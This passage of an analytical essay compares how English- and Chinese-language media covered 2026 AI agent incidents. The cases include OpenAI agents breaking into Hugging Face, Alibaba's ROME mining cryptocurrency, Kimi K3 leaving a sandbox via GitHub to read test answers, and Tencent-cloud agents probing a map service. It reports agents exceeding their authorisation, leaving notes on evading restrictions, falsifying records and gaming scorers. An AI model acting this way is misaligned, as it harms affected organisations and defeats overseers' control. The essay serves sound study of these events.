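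Writers who saw the incident as an early sign of a larger danger called for the strongest response. On 22 July, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) raised the prospect of regulation and quoted Connor Leahy, of the campaign group Control AI, on the alarm in Washington. In September, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) told readers of *The Nation*, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively."

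This frame's argument rests on a trend, so it doesn't need a rebellious machine or much damage. Soares told The New York Times that the agents had shown a willingness to "grab useful resources". In July the resource was internet access, and Soares expects energy and computing power to follow. A global slowdown is a reasonable remedy if the trend continues that far, but the article quotes nobody who doubts that it will. This frame is also the only one of the four whose main remedy requires other governments to take part.

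### Did the agents go rogue?

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made the main objection to the word "rogue". The day after OpenAI's admission, he told the AP that the word treats the software as a person and so makes OpenAI look less responsible, even though switching off the safeguards was "a human decision". Oli Buckley, a security specialist quoted in The Debrief, thought the models had pursued their objective further than their operators expected, but without malice. Newport added that the exercises are designed to measure models' ability to get around restrictions and break into servers.

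Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" in a limited sense. He told *Scientific American* that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI had intended, even if the model had no malicious goals of its own, and that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* went further. It granted that the AI was in some sense doing what it had been told, but answered, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" It cited the old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Platformer, whose columnist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, argued that a company under attack won't much care whether the attacker is sentient, and that laboratories can be responsible for models they don't fully control.

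Later evidence supports the critics' view that the agents weren't malicious. METR's investigators found that agents had tried to fool a scorer, but saw no sign that they were revolting against people. OpenAI had also made trouble more likely. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way, so many agents had an impossible task and a lot of computing power to use on it. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced similar cheating, which may have contributed to the incident.

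The claim that the agents did what they were told is much harder to defend, and calling them obedient tools is as inaccurate as calling them rebels. According to METR, the instructions allowed them to use only one specified vulnerability in each exercise. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, but joined in anyway. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Some agents risked failing their own exercise to collect information for the others, which is hard to describe as single-minded pursuit of an assigned goal. The explanation may be mundane, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate on some tasks and the agents may have treated each other's messages as instructions.

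Woodward, Buckley and Newport made their arguments in July, when little of this was public. Higgins (2026) had less excuse in October for writing, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, that the agents were "not properly restricted" and had followed a logical path to an outside server. This description is fair about the technical barrier but ignores the instructions.

The reply to the critics is therefore stronger than their objection, but it does little to justify the word "rogue". A harmful act that nobody authorised deserves attention whatever produced it, and "unauthorised" conveys this without suggesting a will, as does "misaligned", which OpenAI used in August. Many readers will probably take "rogue" to mean what Astral Codex Ten says the policy analyst Samuel Hammond means by it, an AI that has left its servers and is evading human control. Hammond put the Hugging Face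 case in a milder category. The August reports bring it somewhat closer to his stricter category, because agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own systems and practised falsifying their records, but the falsification was aimed at the scorer.

Cools's concern that the word "rogue" makes readers blame OpenAI less is plausible but unproven. Reuters opened its story with an agent that "went rogue", but in the same story it reported that Greg Casar, a congressman, had called for mandatory testing of AI companies' models. An experiment could test the concern by comparing readers who saw the story with the word and readers who saw it without.

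The AP eventually sided with the critics. In September it warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and advised them to explain what a system does, who built it and whom it could affect (Anika Collier Navaroli, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). The advice angered some AI enthusiasts, according to Landymore's *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (2026). It is also at odds with the AP's own July coverage, including the Skynet feature and *AI models' breakout from human control sparks 'told-you-so' moment*, a report about a system that "breaks free of human control". Navaroli compares the agents to a child who works out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. The comparison counters the science-fiction framing well, but it understates an attack that used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws.

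### From one agent to 700

Most early reports described a single agent, or one or two models, that broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, compared it to a student going to "the teacher's house" for the answer key, in comments to the AP. This account was a reasonable reading of OpenAI's first statement.

Doubts about OpenAI's account appeared within a week. On 27 July, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* that holes were forming in the company's story. Some people on social media decided that the incident was a marketing stunt. Platformer called that idea ridiculous because OpenAI had lost control of its models and law enforcement was involved. Sources told Reuters that the attacker had gone unidentified for about a week and that an agent had left notes on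 how to get around OpenAI's restrictions. These details made the company look less attentive and the agent more cunning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* recast the notes as "escape plans for future models".

OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August extended the story's timeline from a few days to several months. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) called the details "chilling". The reports of 26 August then changed the accounts of the attack's scale and motive. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported about 700 attackers "instead of one or two". *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) explained that media accounts had commonly got the motive wrong, though its own headline still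 used the word "rogue". It also severely criticized OpenAI's monitoring and noted that the company still hadn't published the prompt it gave the agents.

Commentators kept arguing about language after more information came out, even though both sides were working from the same reports. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the August findings as the rise and fall of three "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI, and his post spread widely. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called the summary "dangerously misleading", and Marcus (2026) agreed in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, avoided talk of civilizations but still called the attack "a major warning shot".

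The first stories show little sign of correction. A September copy of *Scientific American*'s news story has the original headline and no correction note. On 12 August, the Deutsche Welle story still described the second model as "pre-release", two weeks after OpenAI had dropped that description. Booth wrote in July that the stolen information helped the models score higher, but OpenAI wrote in August that the attack did not improve their scores.

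These are only a few articles, and most of their errors came from OpenAI's own early account, which the reporters had mostly relayed faithfully. Editors normally correct their reporters' errors, but when a company's account changes, they usually publish a new article and leave the old one alone. Anyone following the story in *Fortune* could therefore read Forlini's explanation of the motive, but a reader who found the Reuters reprint through a search engine would still have read about a single rogue agent.

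### Where China appears

China is a minor presence in most of this coverage, and the Deutsche Welle story, Newport and both *Scientific American* articles don't mention it. Chinese headlines featured the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the break-in. *Scientific American*'s news story reported that the company had used "its own AI", and Astral Codex Ten mentioned an open-weight model without saying which country it came from.

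When English-language outlets mention China, they usually present it as the maker of a useful tool. Reuters introduced GLM-5.2 in its fifth paragraph as the model Hugging Face had used "to contain the attack", and the AP wrote near the end of its story that the company had used a Chinese model "to combat the intrusion". Both verbs overstate the model's role, which was mainly forensic, as did Chinese claims of a rescue. Reuters also described Chinese models as rivals that cost less than American ones and lack their guardrails. The lack of guardrails made the models helpful to Hugging Face and, by implication, to attackers.

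American commentators mainly treated the tool as an embarrassment. Bailey pointed out that an American company had needed a Chinese model to investigate an attack by another American company, and concluded that the United States should build more capable open models. *Global Times* had also used the episode to recommend openness, but it wanted Americans to learn from China. Platformer connected the incident to an existing dispute over whether Washington should impose sanctions on Chinese developers for training their models on the output of American ones. Hugging Face's experience had strengthened the case for keeping open models available, which made such sanctions harder to argue for.

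Only the New York Times article treats China as a possible partner. It first describes China as the other competitor in a race that leaves too little time for safety. Soares then mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping warned against "loss of control" of AI. The article adds that some people took the phrase to mean humanity losing control of the technology, which leaves open whether Xi meant the same thing as Soares.

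## What changes when the agent is Chinese

The Hugging Face story had an American culprit and a Chinese helper, so it can't show whether outlets were reacting to what the agents did or to where they came from. Incidents with a Chinese agent offer a rough test. If outlets frame incidents out of national loyalty, Chinese outlets should excuse a Chinese agent, and English-language outlets should be harsher on it than on an American one. If they follow the facts, they should cover similar behaviour similarly in both languages.

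Three cases reached the news in 2026. ROME, an experimental agent from an Alibaba laboratory, apparently mined cryptocurrency. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left a sandbox to look up the answers to a test. Agents on Tencent's cloud broke rules while researching the entrances to Chengdu Zoo.

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mine

On 31 December 2025, researchers at a laboratory associated with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, posted a paper about a system for building agents. The system combines a sandbox called Rock, a training framework called Roll, and a tool that manages an agent's objectives and constraints. Roll uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The researchers used the system to create ROME, an open-source agent trained on more than a million records of tasks. ROME was good at ordinary work such as coding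 and planning trips.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about the researchers' training servers. The alerts flagged attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers concluded that the agent, ROME, had used graphics processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection from inside a network that lets an outside computer in.

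ROME's assigned task didn't require these behaviours. The researchers called them "unsafe" and wrote that they arose "without any explicit instruction". The researchers blamed reinforcement learning, tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training.

The story reached English-language news in March 2026. Live Science's headline says an agent "broke out" and mined "without permission", and a subheading reads "AI wants to break free". The article itself explains that ROME didn't go "rogue" or consciously decide to mine anything. *Scientific American* later did much the same with OpenAI's agents, running a dramatic headline and correcting it in the text. The Live Science article mentions that the researchers were Chinese, but the headline doesn't, and the article draws no conclusion from it. It recommends stronger safeguards for agents in general.

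### Agent or intruder?

Some readers of the paper suspected that a human attacker was responsible for the tunnel and the mining. A tunnel that lets an outsider in would be very useful to an attacker but of little use to an agent already running inside Alibaba's cloud, and criminals often mine cryptocurrency on other people's processors. ROME might, for example, have carelessly installed a malicious software package, which then opened the tunnel and started the mining.

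The researchers had the logs, and they attributed the behaviour to the agent and linked it to its tool use and code execution. This is evidence against an ordinary break-in, but weaker evidence against a malicious package, because an agent also installs packages by using tools and running code. The best test would be to check whether ROME wrote the tunnel and mining commands itself or whether they came from something it had installed.

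The reinforcement learning explanation also has a gap, because although such training can reward unexpected shortcuts, it's not obvious how mining would have raised ROME's score. Live Science concedes that nobody knows where the idea of mining came from. The researchers' account is still more likely, since they had far more information than their critics. They also had little obvious reason to invent it, because China has cracked down on cryptocurrency mining since 2021 and the servers were Alibaba's own.

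If ROME did it, Alibaba lost control of an agent, but if an attacker did it, Alibaba was the victim of a fairly common crime and should check its software packages more carefully. The opposite happened at Hugging Face in July, when what looked like a criminal turned out to be a group of agents.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on the 27th. In early August the American start-up Frontier Security reported that the model had cheated in a test of its cybersecurity skills.

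*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Frontier's own report at length. Kimi K3 was supposed to solve a hacking puzzle in a sandbox that blocked most websites. The sandbox allowed access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because it needed GitHub to maintain software packages. Kimi K3 examined its network connection with ordinary commands and found that it could reach the site. The test's official files were also on GitHub, so the model downloaded them and read the solution instead of solving the puzzle itself.

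Frontier called this "specification gaming", which means achieving the measured goal in a way the tester didn't intend. The model escaped only in the broad sense, through a connection somebody had left open, and it took only public material.

English-language reports disagreed about whose sandbox this was. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) described an environment "developed by" the British AI institute, AISI. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story, called it a sandbox "from the British government's AI Security Institute", and the AI-generated summary above the article shortened this to a British government sandbox. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents,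 placed the tests in the UK. A reader could easily conclude that a Chinese model had defeated the British government's security.

Frontier's report settles most of this. Frontier ran the test itself with Inspect, a free toolkit that AISI publishes. RANE's *china moonshot ai escapes sandbox during testing* (2026), a short bulletin from a risk-analysis company, got both points right. A separate assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), may have added to the confusion.

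Frontier and AISI still disagree about who left the connection open. Frontier says it used Inspect's default sandbox unchanged and didn't deliberately allow internet access. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) quotes an AISI spokesperson who called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users are responsible for configuring the tool.

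UK AISI's documentation gives each side some support. *Cybench* covers one set of hacking exercises that runs on Inspect, though not necessarily the set that Frontier used. It warns of "potential internet access", depending on the configuration, so careful users had notice. But the warning describes one type of sandbox as the default, while a heading gives that label to another. The first can filter websites and the second has unrestricted access, so a tester who relied on "the default" might reasonably not have known which one they were using.

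### Two ways to read the same escape

Chinese technology writers described the escape in blunt terms. On 8 August, QbitAI's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had "lost control too" and that a "top-student AI" had fled its sandbox just to find answers. The article uses both 失控 (out of control) and 越狱 (prison break), the same words that Chinese outlets had applied to OpenAI's models. It makes clear that 越狱 here does not refer to a user tricking the model with a prompt.

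QbitAI's tone is playful. It expressed relief that the model had only sneaked a look at the answers, and joked about internet users disappointed that Google's Gemini hadn't escaped yet. But it printed the harshest criticism from Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, who said that Kimi K3 lacked the guardrails other advanced models usually have. It also repeated an X user's suspicion that AI companies now use escapes to show off their models.

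Three days later, National Business Daily asked in a headline whether the model was out of control or the test was flawed (*Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？*, 2026). The original headline also included the finding that Chinese models were far less capable of cyberattacks than American ones. Wang Tiezhen, formerly of Hugging Face, told the newspaper that Kimi K3 had used an existing connection and shown no attacking behaviour. He still wanted auditors independent of the model companies.

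English-language outlets also reported that Kimi K3 had not attacked anyone. Bloomberg said so in its second paragraph, and The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) added in its headline that the model "didn't need to hack anything". The outlets differed more in how they interpreted this. The Next Web reported Frontier's argument that the case was worse than it looked because anyone could already download Kimi K3, whereas the American models that had escaped were either unreleased or running with safeguards that testers had lowered.

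Bloomberg wrote that Kimi K3 had "stunned the world" with its performance and quoted Singer's view that its lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". *National Business Daily* presented the model's weakness as reassuring. This was quite a change of emphasis from July, when Chinese outlets celebrated a Chinese model's skill in cyber defence, although a model can be useful for analysing an attack but poor at carrying one out.

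The assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leading models at hacking. *National Business Daily* gives the figures:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting 41 flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code the attacker likes | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
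| Progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company | Step 17, on average | Step 28.5, on average |

Singer's phrase is therefore misleading if "very good" refers to skill. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had a way in. *National Business Daily* also reported this, though not in the headline.

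Singer was mainly talking about restraint, and Frontier's test can't show that Kimi K3 is less restrained than American models unless those models are tested with the same open connection. Frontier itself predicts in its report that any sufficiently capable agent would find such a path. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, was not surprised either. He told reporters that a model with a goal and no clearly defined limits will look for its own way to the answer.

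The argument about downloadable weights is stronger, because Moonshot can't withdraw a model that people have already copied. The same would be true of an American open-weight model, but coverage that calls Kimi K3 "China's" can make the problem sound Chinese.

### Nationality in the headline

Bloomberg, The Next Web and the technology site Engadget all put China in their headlines. Engadget's was *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* (Moon, 2026). In July, similar outlets had usually written "OpenAI" without "American". Part of the reason must be that fewer English-speaking readers have heard of Moonshot than of OpenAI. Xinhua also identified a foreign company's models by country when it called OpenAI's models "US AI" in a headline.

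Writers for security specialists paid less attention to the agent's country of origin. Ticong's headline mentions a "sandbox gap" and Paganini's a "misconfiguration", and neither mentions China. Their readers run sandboxes and can fix them. Frontier's advice to the same people was to block network access unless the test needs it, and to check what the model did as well as what it scored.

Even specialists sometimes used labels that didn't fit the case. Paganini mentions Felony Bench, a website that counts escaped models and had recorded seven incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also listed Kimi K3 for downloading a public file. The OECD's database more precisely classed the case as a hazard because it caused no known harm.

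### Agents at the zoo

In October, a group of international researchers called Swarmchasers reported that agents running on Tencent's cloud had been trying to get past the defences of Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, to find out which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports 2,818 attempts, many of which failed or ended at a page designed to stop bots. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports more than 2,600 in 11 days. The researchers also hid a message where the agents would find it, and the agents answered.

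Tencent said on 16 October that the agents were evaluating models from other developers and had shown "unintended" browsing behaviour. It said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that it had found no deliberate targeting. It promised tighter access controls and closer monitoring.

Tencent's phrase "unintended web-browsing behavior" is about as mild as "behaviour deviating from expectations", the term China's cybersecurity standards committee uses for misbehaving models. It also resembles Anthropic's description of its own incidents as mostly an operational failure. Both companies used words that suggest a technical fault, and both offered a technical fix. Tencent also had a competitive reason to deny deliberate targeting, because readers might otherwise have suspected it of taking data from Alibaba, a rival.

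English-language writers used "rogue" for these agents as freely as they had for OpenAI's. The News International's *China's Tencent warns AI agents aren't browsing the web as expected* (2026) called the behaviour "rogue yet unintended". Thorbecke (2026) treated the affair as funny but serious in *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*, a column that The Straits Times also carried. Thorbecke writes that the agents "just really want to find the best way into the zoo", but also calls the case a "warning shot" and asks AI companies to disclose more about what their agents do.

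OpenAI's agents had also worked around barriers to finish a task, but the coverage didn't treat that as funny. The tone seems to differ because of the harm involved, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, while Tencent's repeatedly queried a map service about a zoo.

The label "rogue Chinese AI" may also be inaccurate, because it is unclear whether the agents' models were Chinese. The agents ran on a Chinese company's cloud and affected another Chinese company. In its reported statement, Tencent said that its own models weren't behind the activity, but didn't say who had developed the ones that were.

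### How Chinese companies disclose incidents

The Straits Times wrote that this appeared to be the first case of rogue agents that a major Chinese company had acknowledged. The News International called it the first known case, without the "appeared". Both overlooked ROME, which researchers linked to Alibaba had publicly described almost ten months earlier. The claim is defensible only if a research paper doesn't count as an acknowledgement by the company.

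Chinese developers may be most open in their research papers. Moonshot gave Bloomberg no immediate comment on Frontier's test and declined to discuss it with *National Business Daily*. But the newspaper found a relevant warning in the technical report that Moonshot's Kimi team had published on 27 July, before the test became news. The team wrote that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

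The team had seen some of this itself in early experiments with ordinary software containers, when agents did unexpected things that repeatedly crashed or froze the underlying system. The team didn't want to limit the agents too much, because difficult tasks may require them to attach disks or start their own virtual machines. It therefore gave each agent a small, isolated virtual machine, where the agent could do more with less risk to everything else.

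This is useful to other engineers, arguably more so than an apology, but much less useful to a journalist on a deadline because it doesn't describe a particular incident with a date and a victim. ROME's story took more than two months to get from a paper to the news. OpenAI's statement of 21 July, which had a victim and a chief executive to quote, made headlines around the world within a day.

Tencent made its statement after outsiders had already published the story. OpenAI's case is partly similar, since it came forward only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Anthropic did more than any of these companies by searching its own records and reporting what it found. Three Chinese cases are too few to establish a national habit. Moonshot also had an excuse for its silence that the others lacked, because Frontier had run the test and Moonshot may not have had the logs.

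### Are Chinese models too weak to be dangerous?

Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies discuss. According to Reuters, which Thorbecke cites in an earlier column, Xu thought that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". He acknowledged a need for balance. Huawei sells AI chips, so a faster pace would benefit its business.

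Xu is partly right. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that an escaped Chinese model would, for now, do less damage than an American one. But an agent doesn't need to be at the frontier to act outside its instructions. ROME apparently did so in 2025, and Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking when it left its sandbox. If agents misbehave before they can do great harm, Chinese developers can study the misbehaviour now, and speeding up would mainly make their mistakes more harmful.

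Other Chinese developers seem to recognise the problem. Thorbecke reports that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, describes agent behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". The word may be less dramatic than it sounds, because security engineers routinely treat a component as untrustworthy when they design a barrier around it, even if it has never done anything wrong. Still, the assumption is sensible for a company that wants people to use its agents.

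The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a Malaysian reprint of a Reuters story from late September, reports that "Chinese-powered" agents have learnt to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure, citing research documents and experts. "Chinese-powered" is helpful because it identifies the model inside an agent without implying that a Chinese company was operating the agent. "Lie and scheme" is a stronger description, since an agent can hide a failed step without having any longer plan. The headline ends by comparing the agents with "their US rivals", so the story presents deception as a trait that Chinese and American agents share.

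Thorbecke, who cites both Xu and DeepSeek, thinks it would be wrong for either country to accelerate. Thorbecke also points out that Chinese companies are putting a lot of resources into agents and that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. With so many models in use, even a low rate of misbehaviour could cause regular incidents.

### Kimi K3 and Claude compared

Claude's incidents are the closest American match for Kimi K3's escape because both models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents were also trying to cheat on a test, as Scientific American reported, but they broke through a barrier.

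| | Kimi K3 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | GitHub was on the sandbox's list of permitted sites | Anthropic and a contractor misunderstood each other about internet access |
| What the model did | Downloaded public files containing the answers | Entered the systems of three organisations |
| Who ran the test | Frontier Security, which has no known link to Moonshot | Anthropic and its contractor |
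| Who disclosed it | Frontier Security | Anthropic |
| Developer's response | No comment | A detailed report that mostly blamed the test set-up |
| Access to the model | Anyone can download it | Anthropic controls it |

Claude did more harm than Kimi K3, because the incidents Anthropic disclosed affected real organisations and Kimi K3 attacked nobody. An outlet that judged only by outcomes would cover Kimi K3 less harshly.

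The Chinese articles treat the Chinese agent more gently, and the facts mostly justify this. QbitAI describes both cases in the same article and mentions a faulty test environment in each. It lists what Claude did to real systems but doesn't call Claude malicious or emphasize that it is American. *National Business Daily* stresses the contrast more. It reports that dozens of members of the US Congress had demanded explanations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had asked American companies to pause development. It mentions no reaction from a Chinese regulator. Both are commercial publications, so their coverage can't show how *Global Times* or the security ministry would treat an escape by a Chinese agent.

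The Next Web is the clearest English-language example. It acknowledges that the American models hacked real companies and that Kimi K3 only cheated on a test, then gives Frontier's reasons for thinking that Kimi K3 might be no safer. Those reasons concern public weights and missing guardrails, and The Next Web says that Kimi isn't "uniquely reckless", though a Chinese reader could see this as changing the standard to criticise a Chinese model. A fairer test of national bias would need an American open-weight model that left a sandbox in the same way. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the extra concern was about openness rather than China.

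The companies' behaviour probably affected the coverage too. Anthropic gave reporters its own explanation of what had gone wrong, while Moonshot gave them nothing. The first stories therefore carried Singer's remark about a hacking model without a response from the developer. The fullest defence of Kimi K3 came four days later, in Chinese, from a former Hugging Face employee.

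## What systematic studies of AI news show

A few selected articles can show that a framing exists, but not how common it is. A critic of Chinese media could accurately quote *Global Times* on the Hugging Face break-in, and a defender could just as accurately quote Xinhua's first report. Interviewing journalists doesn't settle the question either. Those Kuai interviewed rejected the label "media hype" and called their AI coverage balanced, as most journalists anywhere probably would.

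Systematic studies of news usually rely on content analysis, in which researchers decide in advance which articles to include, sort them all into the same written categories, and check that a second person or a computer sorts them the same way. No published content analysis appears to compare Chinese and English coverage of the 2026 incidents. The existing studies mostly use articles from before 2025, when AI agents were rarely in the news, so they are best treated as a baseline for later coverage.

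### English-language news before the escapes

One of the more careful comparisons of countries leaves out China. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with 921,057 links and kept the 178,172 that led to established news sites. They could read only 31,252 of these, because the other pages had disappeared or were behind paywalls. OpenAI's model GPT-4o helped to find the 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI, then sorted the harms into seven categories. On a test sample of 300 harms that the researchers had labelled by hand, it achieved an F1 score of 0.90. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the model's labels are right with how many true cases it finds.)

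Coverage differed by country. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of the South African articles and 25.1 percent of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse of AI appeared in 38.6 percent of the Australian articles and 31.1 percent of the American ones.

The category closest to loss of control is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which was most common in Israel (21.4 percent) and the United States (20.0 percent). The category is very broad, covering both articles in left-leaning American outlets about matters such as ChatGPT's crude guardrails and articles in right-leaning ones about AI destroying humankind. The same percentage in two countries could therefore reflect quite different concerns.

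Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a narrower category, "existential risks", which includes loss of control. In English-language news from 27 countries over the same period, these risks appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles that reported harm (about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of the 42,853 collected). The figure for Europe was 9.0 percent. The two-point gap may not mean much, because GPT-4o's F1 score was only 0.60 in this study and it put about 15 percent of the test sample into a plainly wrong category.

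### Why studies of WeChat disagree

*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* compared 140,000 articles about AI published on *People's Daily Online* and WeChat from 2015 to 2018. It found the two "surprisingly similar", with companies and political figures dominating the discussion, although the researchers had expected writers on WeChat to challenge the official view. Censorship could explain the similarity, but so could a shared dependence on companies for news about AI. If the similarity lasted until 2026, it would help explain how the story of a Chinese rescue could spread from a commercial financial site to Xinhua without anyone ordering it.

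*Scrutinizing Algorithms* (2024), the research behind Sixth Tone's article, gives a very different impression of the same platform. Sixth Tone describes three criticisms that the researchers found in the 23 investigations from 2019 to 2023: machine logic was intruding on human activities such as dating, apps were turning everyday life into data, and algorithms were leaving people less able to make their own decisions. Under the third, it describes workers who had "lost control of their time". Chinese journalists were writing about a loss of control years before the 2026 incidents, but in these stories delivery riders and office workers lost control while the systems did what companies wanted.

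Both findings can be true, because the first study covers a huge number of mostly ordinary articles, while the second covers the most influential investigations, which are likely to be more critical than the average article. Reading only one study could leave someone with a badly mistaken idea of WeChat. Sixth Tone also reports that American investigations are more concerned than Chinese ones with discrimination, such as racial bias in software that predicts crime. This is plausible, but the 23 investigations are all Chinese, so the comparison doesn't come from a matched sample.

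Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, come closer to a matched comparison of Chinese and Western coverage. They found *The Washington Post* more critical of AI than the *South China Morning Post*, which presented the technology as a source of economic growth and global influence. However, both newspapers publish in English, and the *South China Morning Post* is a Hong Kong paper that Alibaba bought in 2016, so the result is weak evidence of what readers in mainland China see.

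### What incident collections count

The people and software that compile databases of AI incidents also choose what to include, so counting the entries for each country does not avoid the problem of selecting articles.

The collection most relevant to loss of control comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts sharing screenshots or links that showed AI systems misbehaving. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and used a cheap AI model to narrow them to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

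The 183,420 "transcripts" in the abstract are posts, many of which contained no credible evidence. The total of 698 incidents depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182.

The Chinese government blocks X, and most people in mainland China would complain about an agent on a Chinese platform instead. The collection will therefore miss many incidents involving Chinese users and the products they prefer, which makes Chinese AI look safer than it is. Double counting could create a smaller bias in the other direction. To merge duplicate reports, the researchers' software looked for 20 product and company names, including DeepSeek and Kimi but not Alibaba's Qwen or ByteDance's Doubao. It skipped this step for reports about unlisted products, so it was more likely to count those incidents twice.

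Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that X over-represents technology professionals. They also warn that they don't know how many interactions went well, so nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from their count. Their monthly count of incidents rose from 65 to 319 during the study, but this could reflect worse behaviour, more agents in use or more people posting about them.

The AI Incident Database relies on people to find and write up cases, so editors' choices affect what it contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 records added between February and April, of which seven concern agents or similar software that went wrong. The largest group is 22 scams and consumer frauds. At least nine of these come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, because Atherton had been searching news sources in that region for cases the database had missed, some dating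 from 2023 and 2024. The cluster reflects that search, not a sudden shift of fraud to the Balkans, and an equally determined search in Chinese would presumably raise China's total too.

Two collections of incidents describe the same accident differently. Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, was involved in a 13-hour failure at the company's cloud business, AWS. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call it an "outage of AWS infrastructure", which sounds like a failure affecting much of the internet. Atherton describes an outage in mainland China of Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. A researcher looking for American agents that had caused trouble in China would find the case in Atherton's collection but overlook it in Shaffer Shane and colleagues'.

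The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor with about 18,000 entries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that AI models decide which news events count as incidents. Another model then uses three articles to write the title and summary and fill in the country where the event occurred. The system chooses these articles partly by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries. The OECD doesn't check the articles' accuracy.

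A single country label works better for a car crash than for an escaped AI agent, whose developer may be in a different country from the incident. The monitor placed Kimi K3's test in the UK, so using that label to count incidents by the developer's nationality would give the wrong result.

The monitor can also split one incident into two. It normally gathers articles for four days after an event first appears, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to show up as a separate event. OpenAI's admission came five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Unless the software recognised the connection, the monitor could have recorded the same break-in twice, once as an attack by an unknown intruder and once as an attack by an American company's agents. The model also writes each summary when the entry is added, which in this case was before much of the correction that followed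 in August.

Some entries mix events with commentary. The OECD's *AI Escapes Control in US, Sparks Security Fears* combines reports of escaped software with American officials' warnings about China's progress in AI. A search for "China" and "escapes control" would find it, although the summary mentions no escaped Chinese system. The summary reports that AI software had infiltrated computer systems, but the explanation below it says no harm had yet occurred.

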